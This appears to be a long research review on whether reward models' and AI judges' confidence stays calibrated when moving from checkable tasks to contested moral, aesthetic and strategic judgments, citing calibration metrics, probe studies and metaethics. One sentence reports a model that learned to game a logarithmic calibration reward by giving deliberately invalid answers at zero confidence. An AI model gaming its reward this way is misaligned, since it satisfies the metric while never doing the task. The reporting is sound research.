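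A majority label depends on who votes and how many people vote. If 60% of a large population prefer answer A to answer B, a random panel of five will choose B about 32% of the time. A judge that always picked the population's preferred answer would be marked wrong on nearly a third of such questions. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which trains a judge of speech quality, makes the related point that an accuracy near 70% means something different when people disagree than when the labels are nearly deterministic.

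Expert consensus is strongest in fields such as chemistry, where experiments can test what experts believe. Philosophers often have no consensus. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) notes that they are very far from agreeing on the hardest questions. Expert opinion also changes. The essay's example is logical positivism, the doctrine that a statement has no meaning unless it is verifiable or true by definition. Serious philosophers once believed it, but philosophers today plausibly know it to be false. Confidence that matches expert consensus is therefore a forecast of what experts think at a particular time.

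A developer can instead write down what a good answer is and check verdicts against that document. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) uses Röttger and colleagues' distinction between annotation that describes raters' own beliefs and annotation that prescribes one belief for all of them to apply. Under a prescribed belief, a rater who disagrees with it has made a mistake. Testing is easy for a rule such as "never recommend a dose without a warning" and harder for a rule that answers must be respectful, because raters have to interpret "respectful" and may disagree again. A good result would show that the reward model applies the document correctly, but not whether the document is a good one.

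### Vote shares and the chance of being right

An 80% vote share differs from an 80% chance of being right, but common explanations of calibration fit both. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* quotes one that requires an event with a 70% probability to happen 70% of the time. The "event" could be a person choosing a given label or the model being right.

Validating a reward model's uncertainty estimate on mathematics tests only whether the estimate tracks the chance of being right. Competent markers nearly all accept the same answer to a mathematics problem, but they differ over a eulogy, and the developer can't tell from the mathematics results whether the estimate will track that spread of opinion.

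*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that the two readings can differ widely. The experiment used ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which people decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Its makers picked items on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, then collected 100 new votes on each. The experiment compared two classifiers on the roughly 1,500 items from one of the dataset's three sources. One was RoBERTa, a standard language model of the time, trained for the task. The other was an "oracle" that gave the exact shares of the 100 votes for each item.

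RoBERTa had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the oracle, 0.14 compared with 0.25, even though RoBERTa agreed with the majority on only 74% of items and the oracle matched human opinion as accurately as possible.

ECE compares confidence with accuracy, and accuracy here meant agreement with the majority. The oracle's top answer is always the majority answer, so its accuracy is 1 in every bin. Its confidence is the share of people who chose that answer. On an item where voters split 60–30–10, it is counted as right but reports 0.6, a gap of 0.4. The oracle's ECE is therefore 1 minus the average share of the top answer, and a score of 0.25 means that share averaged 75%. To reach zero, the oracle would have to report certainty on every item, including those that divided voters almost evenly.

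The oracle's confidence is the share of individual votes for its answer, but the test scores that answer against the winner of the vote. If we read its confidence as the chance of matching the majority, the oracle is underconfident, and ECE measures this correctly. If researchers instead scored it against one randomly chosen voter per item, its top answer on a 60–30–10 item would match 60% of the time, and its ECE would be zero apart from sampling error. Reward models usually learn from individual choices, so one that had learned the vote shares perfectly would look underconfident when tested against majority labels.

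Baan and colleagues propose measuring calibration item by item, against the human shares themselves. Write *f(x)* for the model's probabilities on item *x* and *π(x)* for the shares of the human votes. Their entropy calibration error compares how spread out the two are:

$$\text{EntCE}(x) = H(f(x)) - H(\pi(x))$$

Here *H* is entropy, which is zero when all the probability sits on one answer and largest when it is spread evenly. Their ranking score, RankCS, is the share of items on which the model and the voters put the answers in the same order. Their distribution calibration error is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities:

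$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \bigl|f_c(x) - \pi_c(x)\bigr|$$

Suppose the voters split 60–30–10 and a model predicts 10–30–60. The entropies are identical, so EntCE is zero even though the model swaps the most and least popular answers. RankCS counts the item as a failure. DistCE is 0.5, half its maximum. It is the strictest of the measures because it is zero only when every share matches.

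| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Oracle (exact vote shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| RankCS (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of EntCE (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average DistCE (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

Temperature scaling, the most common fix for overconfidence, divides a model's raw scores by a single constant so that its probabilities become less extreme. It cut RoBERTa's ECE by more than three quarters but barely changed the distance between the model's probabilities and the human vote shares. The model was badly wrong on fewer items afterwards, but it also matched the voters almost exactly on fewer items.

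To estimate a realistic best score, the researchers twice drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and treated the vote shares as a classifier's predictions. The two sets of errors had nearly the same distribution, with a divergence of 0.004. RoBERTa's divergence was 0.688 before scaling and 0.611 after. Scaling also cut its ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, so a developer who looked only at ECE would have thought the problem nearly solved.

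These measures need many votes on each item, but most datasets record only one. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* also warns that a single distribution can misrepresent the groups within it. An 80% share for A may come from a population in which four fifths of people are certain of A and the rest are certain of B.

Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, compared models' answer probabilities with human vote shares on everyday moral questions. One item asked which is less ethical, posting amateur work on a piano forum or being angry with a boyfriend for not trusting the speaker about where she is. Eighty per cent of the human verdicts were for the anger. GPT-4o gave that answer a probability of 99.8%, and three smaller models gave it between 2% and 25%. GPT-4o was right if the standard is the majority vote, but about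 20 points too confident if the standard is the vote share. Training the smaller models on human verdicts reduced their distance from the vote distribution, as the study measured it, by between 5% and 32%. These are old models, but the result suggests that developers can train models towards vote shares where they have them.

### The same model as author, judge and debater

The confidence a model shows on a contested question can also depend on the task it has been given. For *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions that each have two defensible answers. The questions come from ten datasets and cover moral dilemmas, social norms, matters of taste, political controversies and open scientific questions. Where vote counts existed, the researchers generally kept questions on which no answer won more than 70% of the votes.

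They put the questions to five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Mistral 7B) in three roles. As an answer generator, the model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As a judge, it assessed two short texts, one arguing for each side, written by another copy of the same model. Some judges scored each text separately from 0 to 10, and others compared the two and could declare a tie. In the debating role, two copies argued for three rounds and a third copy decided who had won. Every role included a way to stay neutral, because in early trials GPT-4o usually picked a side when it had no neutral option.

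| Role | What counted as neutral | Average share of neutral verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer generator | Calling the question debatable | 70% |
| Judge scoring each text separately | Equal scores | 39% |
| Debate | A tie after the debate | 33% |
| Judge comparing the two texts | A tie | 6% |

The averages give equal weight to all fifty combinations of model and dataset. Individual models changed more than the averages did. Llama 3.1 70B was neutral on about 61% of the questions when it generated answers and on 0.3% when it compared texts as a judge. In debates, the outcome depended mostly on which model was judging and hardly at all on which models had argued.

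Some of this drop is legitimate, since a judge can find one essay on cranberry juice better argued than another without believing that cranberry juice prevents infections. Equal scores don't always indicate neutrality either, since the researchers found that judges often gave them when both texts were well written. The benchmark also mixes questions that presumably have an unknown answer, such as whether parallel universes exist, with questions that may have no answer, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The researchers accept that neutrality is not always the right response to disagreement.

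The experiment did not collect stated confidence, but it ran each judge three times, so agreement between runs can serve as a crude measure of confidence. On the datasets with known human votes, the judges whose verdicts varied least between runs were the furthest from the human distribution. Estimating confidence by sampling such a judge repeatedly would give high values on exactly the questions that divide people. *SpeechCritic* reports something similar for speech quality, where Gemini gave far fewer ties than the human panel. Calibration brought its ties closer to the panel's, but by very different amounts for different aspects of speech.

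So a developer who finds that a model is suitably hesitant when it answers contested questions has learned little about how hesitant it will be as a reward model, even on the same questions. A model's role also affects its confidence on checkable tasks, where the effect is easier to measure. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* compared models' estimates of whether a piece of code was a correct fix when they simply reviewed it and when they first hunted for bugs in it. On one task where the code failed, the reviewer had put the chance of success at 85% and the bug-hunter, an instance of the same model, at 25%. Over 100 tasks, bug-hunting lowered the expected calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.30 and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.37 to 0.24. Running the tests showed which role gave better estimates. To make the same comparison for judgments about two eulogies,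 a developer would first have to choose a standard for judging them and then collect the verdicts it calls for.

### Strategy, aesthetics and ethics

Strategic judgments are the value judgments that most plausibly have a standard of correctness. Once a firm has fixed its goal, such as profit over five years, leaving a market either would or would not serve that goal better than staying. An 80% confidence in that judgment then means the same thing as it does in mathematics. But the judgment is hard to check, because the firm sees the outcome late and only for the option it chose.

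A strategic judgment can be right because the recommended option turns out best, or because it was the best bet on the information available. A firm that stakes everything on a one-in-ten chance has decided badly even if the gamble succeeds. If a reward model assigns 80% confidence to a recommendation, its developer therefore has to say which of these the 80% measures. People can also disagree about goals. A reward model's uncertainty about closing a factory may come partly from doubt about future profits and partly from doubt about what the firm owes its workers. A single number does not separate the two, and later profit figures cannot resolve the second.

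Aesthetic judgments often have a standard once the developer names an audience. For example, someone can ask the dead man's family whether they prefer the first eulogy. Some matters of craft can also be checked, such as whether a sonnet has fourteen lines. But the claim that one eulogy is simply better, for no one in particular, may have no standard at all. On the benign questions of taste in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, the five models called 94% debatable when answering them, but declared a tie on 11% when judging between texts. If there is no fact about which side is better, the remaining 89% are not errors, but any confidence attached to them can only describe the texts or somebody's preferences.

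Aesthetic standards can also conflict. In the speaking-style study, a ranking based only on listeners' votes placed one model's captions above those labeled "oracle" in the benchmark. A judge calibrated to the listeners' votes would then be wrong by the benchmark's reference, and vice versa.

Disputes in ethics are partly about what the standard is. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) surveys how existing benchmarks choose a standard. Some derive their scenarios from moral theories such as utilitarianism, or from a philosopher's ten rules of common morality. Others collect crowd verdicts, for example from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A model could be well calibrated on one kind of benchmark and poorly calibrated on the other.

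LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that it is impossible to benchmark whether an AI system is ethical. Part of their argument is that benchmarks misuse moral dilemmas when they treat one option as correct. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander can pull a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In another, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Philosophers use the pair to examine the principles that might make an act with foreseeable bad consequences permissible in one case and not in the other, so the dilemmas were never meant to supply correct answers. LaCroix and Luccioni also object that such benchmarks assume there are objective moral facts. They would rather researchers talked about values, because researchers would then have to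 state which values they mean and whose.

Their conclusion may be too strong for easy cases. Almost everyone agrees that torturing someone for fun is wrong, so a test can include such items whether or not moral facts exist. But an uncertainty signal is most useful on contested cases, where there is no such agreement to test against.

People and models can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) collected new labels and reasons for 500 items from the ETHICS benchmark. Several models agreed closely with the human majority's labels but gave different reasons. When someone offered a weak excuse for neglecting a duty, people often called the excuse irrelevant to the duty, while models tended to call the surrounding situation morally wrong. If a correct verdict must also rest on acceptable reasons, a calibration test on labels alone counts some of these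 verdicts as correct when they are not.

### Extending human values to new cases

Polls can only cover questions that people have already considered. A reward model will also meet unfamiliar ones, and there the natural standard is what people would conclude if they thought about the question carefully. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, gives reasons to think that this standard may be specific to humans. (Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but writes there only for himself.)

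Carlsmith starts from the idea that philosophers extend concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. They weigh intuitions about particular cases against general principles and revise each in light of the other, hoping to reach a stable fit called reflective equilibrium. Machine-learning researchers would describe the task as generalising beyond the training data. Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs for medical experiments. Different value systems give different answers, and so may different ways of refining the concepts within one system.

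He then suggests that in many such cases there may be no objectively correct way to extend the concept, yet people still care how it is extended. They may also not understand their own preferences well, and those preferences may be complicated and depend on contingent facts about human psychology. If all this is so, teaching an AI system ethics is more like bringing it up in a particular culture than like teaching it mathematics, where all rational beings might converge on the same methods.

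This bears on the transfer premise, although Carlsmith writes about the alignment of AI systems, not calibration. A model can be excellent at mathematics without reasoning about new moral cases as humans would. Suppose it extends the concept of cruelty to new cases in its own consistent way. It will reach the same verdict on every run, the members of an ensemble trained from it may well agree, and its confidence will be high. Even if that confidence accurately reflects where the model's own method leads, it is not yet evidence about where human reflection would lead.

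Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to know how humans would extend their concepts, and he thinks it will be harder to get the systems to extend them the same way. On this view, a developer could ask a capable model to predict what humans would conclude on reflection, instead of asking for its own verdict, and could treat the model's confidence as confidence in that prediction. That confidence could be checked against what humans do conclude, but someone would still have to find that out.

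Asking people what they think may change their answer. Carlsmith describes an AI system that must decide whether some way of influencing a person counts as manipulation. The system can foresee that the person will approve if asked one way and object if asked another. For such questions, there may be no neutral way to elicit the considered judgment that would show whether the system's verdict is right.

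He also notes that different people might extend the same values differently even after reflection, so the developer has to specify whose reflection counts. He doubts that every hard case matters much. An edge case may have no answer, or the features that make it odd may also make it less important. An uncertainty signal that is meaningless on such a question does little harm.

Carlsmith contrasts ethics with forecasting, political argument and the case for a new technology's safety. In those fields the evidence is late or hard to obtain, but researchers can practise on shorter forecasts or older arguments. Ethics, he writes, never provides this kind of empirical feedback. Researchers can find out where opinion has settled, but that doesn't show whether the opinion is right.

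### Three answers about moral confidence

Metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims are about, addresses whether that further question has an answer. Its main positions differ on what calibrated moral confidence could be.

Realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On their view, a model's moral confidence can be calibrated in the ordinary sense: of the verdicts given at 80%, eight in ten are true. Nobody holds the answer key, so nobody can measure this, but a realist may reply that people know plenty of things that they cannot verify. Bentham's Bulldog offers the example of stars that have receded beyond the visible universe, which people know still exist. Evolution did not select humans for true philosophical beliefs, the essay continues, yet they acquired some as a by-product of general reasoning, and AI developers could aim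 at philosophical competence more directly. The author puts the odds that AI systems able to find the right answers to important moral questions are possible in principle at about 60%. (That estimate is itself a confidence that nobody can currently score.)

The star example supports less than it seems to. People believe the distant star exists because astronomers have tested the relevant physics on stars they can see, and the realist has to say what plays the part of that physics in ethics. The essay itself raises a related difficulty, that reasoning may only make beliefs more coherent, so a system that starts with the wrong intuitions stays wrong. A reward model could then draw moral conclusions as reliably as it does mathematical ones and still be wrong because of its premises. Its confidence could correctly reflect the risk of a slip in the argument, but it would not reflect the risk that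 the premises are wrong.

Constructivists hold that moral truths consist in what people would accept under suitable conditions, for example if they were well informed and had reasoned consistently. On this view, calibration still has meaning and is partly testable. Researchers could record a model's verdicts and confidence, give people time, information and the best opposing arguments, and count how many of the verdicts they end up endorsing. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that facts about what people would care about in other circumstances are easier to verify than facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. But a week of reflection only approximates the ideal conditions, and two reasonable descriptions of those conditions may yield different verdicts. Bentham's Bulldog adds that nobody can verify whether constructivism itself is true.

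Expressivists hold that a moral sentence expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and does not describe a fact. Like other non-cognitivists, they deny that moral claims are true or false in the way that factual claims are. Taken at face value, this means that 80% confidence in moral verdicts cannot be checked against the share of them that are true. The 80% might instead measure the strength of an attitude, but a single scale of strength cannot easily show both how bad an act is and how sure the person is. For example, someone can be certain that a white lie is slightly wrong and unsure whether eating meat is gravely wrong.

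Some expressivists explain moral doubt in another way. They say that people who suspect their moral view is mistaken suspect that they would abandon it if they had better information or a better sensibility. An 80% confidence in a view is then a forecast about whether one would keep it after such improvements, and researchers could test that forecast in much the same way as the constructivist's version.

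An expressivist who does not make that move holds that the transfer premise is neither true nor false of ethical verdicts. The developer can still treat the model's confidence as a prediction of what people approve of and test it with polls. A reward model that passed this test would reliably predict people's attitudes, including attitudes that are bad for them to have.

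## The argument that calibration carries over between domains

A developer could settle on a standard for eulogies, such as the choice most mourners would make, so that a verdict on them can be wrong. Even then, a reward model's record on mathematics cannot by itself show whether its uncertainty signal works for eulogies. The argument that it does must rest on how the signal arises. If the process that produces it does not depend on the subject, premises 3 and 4 become plausible, and good results on mathematics are evidence about other subjects too.

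### One internal marker for being right

In the most ambitious version of this argument, a language model has a single internal marker for being right. The model learns from text on every subject, and in all of it people who know an answer write differently from people who are guessing. A model that encoded this difference once and reused it would need less capacity than one that learned it separately for each subject. Stated confidence, repeated sampling and probes would then all be rough measures of the same marker, and a measure that is accurate for questions about prime numbers would have a fair chance of being accurate for judgments of poems.

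Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, ran an early test with GPT-3. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. Each question came with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence level for the model to state, which was the share of questions of that type it had answered correctly. If it had solved 30% of one type of subtraction question, every question of that type was labelled 30%. They then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208.

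| Source of GPT-3's confidence | Brier score, several right answers | Brier score, multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of the word "True" after the answer, after fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Probability GPT-3 gave its own answer, no fine-tuning | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| One fixed number for every question | 0.341 | 0.153 |

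Stated confidence did best on the questions with several right answers, but on multiplication and division it did no better than a fixed number. The three signals ranked in opposite orders on the two tests, so a developer who picked the best one on either test would have picked the worst one for the other. Lin and colleagues also report evidence that GPT-3 generalised by relying on representations from its original training that correlate with its uncertainty, which fits the idea of a shared marker. They mention economic forecasts and open scientific problems as reasons to want calibrated models, but they tested only arithmetic.

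Newer models can produce a useful signal without any such training. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. The AUROC was 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Sonnet. These figures are rough because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight.

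If all these signals reflect one marker, they should roughly agree, and the wording of the request for a confidence should hardly matter. But when the researchers reworded the request in two equivalent ways, the confidence for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Repeated sampling was a weaker signal, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79, because the models often repeated their mistakes. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, three further attempts all gave the same wrong answer. The researchers also dropped a question about the origin of French fries because the answer is disputed. Any test set with an answer key has to leave out such questions, and value judgments are often disputed.

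Even if domains share a marker of uncertainty, the same reading could correspond to different levels of accuracy in each. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions under a preregistered plan. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic puzzles from the American law-school entrance exam, and mostly underconfident on easy science trivia.

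Michael and colleagues built the LifeEval test to vary difficulty without changing the subject. Each question gives a model a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model predicts their age at death and gives a probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the real probability. When the prediction had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, while the real chance was under 10%. Confidence fell as the questions got harder, but less than accuracy did.

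Accuracy at the same stated confidence therefore varied with difficulty, even within one subject. A developer can correct for this in mathematics, where accuracy shows how hard a problem set is, but nobody has a comparable measure for eulogies. The effect may be shrinking, though. The five models trained to reason at length had an average calibration error of 0.04 on LifeEval, compared with 0.15 for the six others, and their overconfidence grew much less with difficulty.

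### Distance from the training data

A signal could also carry over because it measures how unfamiliar an answer is, whatever the subject. In the Bayesian linear layer that RewardUQ tested, uncertainty is high wherever few training pairs differ in the relevant direction, and the formula has no term for topic. A reward model trained mostly on coding help would be uncertain about a villanelle and about maritime law for the same reason. Ensemble spread should behave similarly, since reward models trained on the same comparisons can differ more where comparisons are scarce. Computing this kind of signal in a new domain requires no answer key, which makes it attractive for judgments that can't be checked.

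For calibration to carry over, error must rise with distance from the training data, and at a similar rate in every subject. Suppose a reward model has learned from 99 pairs of coding answers and 99 pairs of eulogies that are equally spread out. In the simplified version of the formula, a new answer one unit out gets an uncertainty of 0.1 in both subjects. But suppose raters picked the better code 95% of the time and the better eulogy only 60% of the time, because they tended to vote for the longer eulogy. The model would then have learned a good rule for code but learned to favor length in eulogies. Collecting more eulogy votes of the same kind would lower the uncertainty further without correcting the mistake. A large distance is a reason for caution in any subject, but a small distance is a reason for trust only where the training labels were good.

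There is also a little evidence against using distance from the training data as a signal of error on checkable tasks. Radharapu and colleagues compared their probe on judge models with several other signals, including the energy score, which other researchers had devised to flag inputs unlike a model's training data. They tested these on JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. The energy score had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.53 for five of seven judges, which is about what guessing gives. It reached 0.68 for a judge based on Alibaba's Qwen 32B, but only 0.49 for a version of the same model with further training as a judge. This was one distance-type score on one benchmark, so better measures of distance may do better.

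### Calibration on many domains at once

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the strongest mathematical support for transfer. Its example is a classifier that gives some patients a 0.9 chance of being ill. In one hospital 95% of these patients are ill, and in another 85%. If the two groups are equally large, the pooled figure is 90% and the classifier looks perfectly calibrated. But the gap suggests that it relies on a feature whose link to illness differs between hospitals, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays. If the figure were 90% in both hospitals, and in many others, it would be more reasonable to expect 90% in a hospital where nobody had checked.

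For an uncertainty signal, the patients are verdicts, being ill corresponds to being right, and the hospitals are subjects such as mathematics, coding and chemistry. The analogy implies that the signal should be calibrated in each subject separately, instead of on a pool of all of them. In the example of sound and misled verdicts, a second checkable domain where 40% of the verdicts at 0.9 were misled, instead of 5%, would have exposed the problem. To be calibrated in both domains, a signal has to distinguish the two kinds and give 0.94 to sound verdicts and 0.14 to misled ones. It would then stay calibrated in a third domain with any share of misled verdicts, as long as each kind kept its accuracy.

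A signal that is calibrated in several domains is also calibrated on any mixture of them. If 90% of the verdicts given with 0.9 confidence are right in mathematics and in chemistry, 90% are right in any pool of the two. This result would cover an uncheckable domain if each of its questions came from one of the checked domains. It does not cover questions that combine several domains, such as judging a business plan, which requires arithmetic, market knowledge and a view of what the firm owes its workers.

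Wald and colleagues go beyond mixtures with a theorem about a simplified world. Translated to verdicts, it runs as follows. Each verdict is right with a fixed probability, the same in every domain. The signal sees a list of features, and each feature follows a bell curve whose centre depends on whether the verdict is right. Some features behave identically in all domains. Others, which the paper calls spurious, behave differently from one domain to the next. The signal is a weighted sum of the features, turned into a probability. If the signal is calibrated in *k* domains, where

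$$k > 2\,d_{\text{spurious}}$$

and the domains are sufficiently different from one another, then its weight on every spurious feature is zero. It follows that the signal is calibrated in every domain of this family, including ones that nobody has tested.

With one spurious feature, the reasoning fits in a few lines. Let the feature be polish, and let *μ* be the gap in average polish between right and wrong verdicts in some domain. Let *σ*² be the variance of polish among verdicts of the same kind, and *w* the weight the signal puts on polish. With the rest of the signal fixed, calibration in several domains requires

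$$w\mu - w^2\sigma^2$$

to have the same value in all of them. Suppose *μ* and *σ*² are both 1 in mathematics and both 2 in coding. With *w* = 1 the expression is 0 in both, so a signal that leans on polish can be perfectly calibrated in each. Now add a domain where polish is unrelated to being right, with *μ* = 0 and *σ*² = 1. The expression there is −1, and only *w* = 0 gives the same value in all three domains. Three is the smallest number greater than twice the one spurious feature.

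The size of the error in the third domain depends on the rest of the signal. If half of all verdicts are right, and the signal's only other feature has a gap of 1 and a variance of 1 in all three domains, verdicts at a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time in mathematics and coding but 75% of the time in the third domain. A developer who could check the third domain would find this error and remove polish from the signal. If the third domain is judging eulogies, the developer cannot check it, and the signal can be perfectly calibrated in mathematics and coding while being off by 15 points on eulogies.

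The theorem's conditions are hard to meet for a real reward model. A probe of a judge's hidden states reads thousands of numbers. If 500 of them changed their meaning with the subject, the theorem would ask for more than 1,000 checkable domains, while Afrin and Shihab's transfer experiments used eight tasks. (The condition is sufficient, so fewer domains might do in practice.)

The requirement that the domains differ enough also matters more here than in the paper. Wald and colleagues prove that almost all possible sets of domains meet it, but developers do not draw checkable domains at random. Checkable tasks all have answers that someone can mark, and they may share other traits, such as explicit steps and short final answers. If polish were equally correlated with correctness in every checkable domain, the requirement would fail, and calibrating on more such domains would not remove polish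 from the signal.

The argument also assumes that the domain has no direct effect on the label, meaning that once the features are known, a verdict's chance of being right does not depend on which domain it comes from. This is plausible for tumours, which look much the same in every hospital, but doubtful when the standard of correctness changes, as it does between mathematics, judged by proof, and eulogies, judged by what the mourners choose. The paper notes that if the domain does affect the label directly, the relation between features and labels in a new domain could be arbitrarily different.

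In the experiments, training for calibration in several domains improved accuracy in new ones. Adding a penalty for miscalibration in any training domain raised a standard classifier's accuracy at detecting tumours in images from an unseen hospital from 67% to 76%. It also raised accuracy at identifying land use from satellite images from 33% to 44% in the unseen region where the classifier did worst. Among several hundred models trained to recognise coloured digits, those with lower average calibration error in the training domains were more accurate on a test set where the link between colour and digit had flipped (correlation −0.92). These main results measure accuracy in new domains, not calibration. The theory covers only linear models with unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues describe it more as a motivation for the method than as a full justification.

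### Probes on judge models

The study closest to the developer's problem comes from Meta. Radharapu and colleagues fitted probes to models used as judges and tested the probes on both correctness and human preference. They fitted each probe on 4,000 verdicts, half from the correctness data and half from the preference data, and tested it on held-out verdicts. The probes read a middle layer of the judge, which worked best in trials. The researchers also instructed the judges to voice any doubts while reasoning, so the probes could pick up on hedging.

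Besides ECE, the researchers report the Kuiper statistic, which does not depend on bins. They sort the verdicts by confidence and keep a running total of outcome minus confidence, giving more weight to the confident verdicts. The statistic is the distance between the highest and lowest points of that total, so a long run of overconfident verdicts makes it large. As with ECE, the best possible value is zero.

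| Judge | Correctness (Kuiper / ECE) | Preference (Kuiper / ECE) | JudgeBench (Kuiper / ECE) | RewardBench (Kuiper / ECE) | AUROC on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.047 / 0.075 | 0.062 / 0.093 | 0.072 / 0.119 | 0.120 / 0.145 | 0.52 |
| Llama 70B | 0.017 / 0.025 | 0.040 / 0.047 | 0.062 / 0.077 | 0.065 / 0.067 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.020 / 0.028 | 0.066 / 0.077 | 0.055 / 0.059 | 0.092 / 0.106 | 0.71 |
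| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.029 / 0.039 | 0.056 / 0.072 | 0.037 / 0.048 | 0.111 / 0.128 | 0.69 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.047 / 0.069 | 0.051 / 0.066 | 0.122 / 0.135 | 0.166 / 0.190 | 0.55 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.017 / 0.018 | 0.034 / 0.039 | 0.075 / 0.074 | 0.128 / 0.140 | 0.63 |

(The J1 judges are versions of the same models with further training as judges.)

On the correctness data, the probes were better calibrated than stated confidence and repeated sampling for all six judges, usually by a wide margin. For example, Llama 70B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.131, compared with 0.025 for the probe. On the preference data, the probes were also better calibrated for the four Llama judges, but a majority vote over ten verdicts was slightly better calibrated for the two Qwen judges.

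The probes' calibration error was higher on preference than on correctness for all six judges by the Kuiper statistic and for five of the six by ECE. The average ECE across the judges was 0.066 on preference and 0.042 on correctness. The study also tested two mixture-of-experts judges, which activate only part of the network for each token. The error was much higher on preference than on correctness for GPT-OSS 20B, but slightly lower for Llama Scout.

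An ECE of 0.066 is still small, and a supporter of transfer could argue that one set of probe weights gave calibrated confidence on both kinds of question, as we would expect if both relied on a single internal marker. But a probe with thousands of weights can also use some for correctness and others for preference, and *The Confidence Manifold* found that the directions for correctness on two datasets were nearly perpendicular.

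Two benchmarks outside the training data gave opposite results. On JudgeBench, the probes were better calibrated than stated confidence and repeated sampling for every judge in the table. On RewardBench, which leans towards chat and human preference, stated confidence was better calibrated for all six judges, with an average ECE of 0.040 compared with 0.129 for the probes. The difference in difficulty explains these results at least as well as the idea that the probes transfer to correctness but not to preference. Judges were right 86% of the time on RewardBench, compared with 67% on JudgeBench and between 58% and 79% on the sets that supplied the probes' training examples. Because the probes were trained on harder questions, they were underconfident on RewardBench, while stated confidence, which is usually too high, happened to be about right.

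Some of the probes were poor at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, the probe for the Llama 8B judge ranked a right verdict above a wrong one only 52% of the time (an AUROC of 0.52), while the Qwen judges' probes did so about 70% of the time. The paper reports AUROC only for JudgeBench, so it does not show how well the probes detect errors on preference data.

None of this tests whether calibration carries over from checkable tasks to value judgments, because every probe the paper describes was trained on both kinds of label. A direct test would train a probe on correctness data alone and measure its calibration on preference, and the two halves of the training data would be enough to run it. The probe behind the reported preference result had already been trained on 2,000 preference verdicts graded against human votes. Radharapu and colleagues list as a limitation that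 their method needs ground-truth verdicts and does not work in domains without them.

### Training models to report calibrated confidence

A probe leaves the judge unchanged. Developers can also train a model to work out and state a calibrated confidence, in the hope that it learns a general habit of checking its own reasoning. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this by changing the reward in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training on checkable tasks gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess pays as much as a well-founded answer. Their version subtracts a penalty:

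$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. With *q* = 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. With *q* = 0.1, the reward for a wrong answer is only −0.01. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating *p*, which gives *p*². The expected reward is therefore highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states that probability accurately.

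The choice of penalty matters. In a simple prediction game, a model trained with a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one learned to give a deliberately invalid answer with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct.

In the main experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information to answer. They then tested it on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, school and competition mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

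| Method | ECE, training task | ECE, unfamiliar datasets | AUROC, training task | AUROC, unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate classifier for confidence | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
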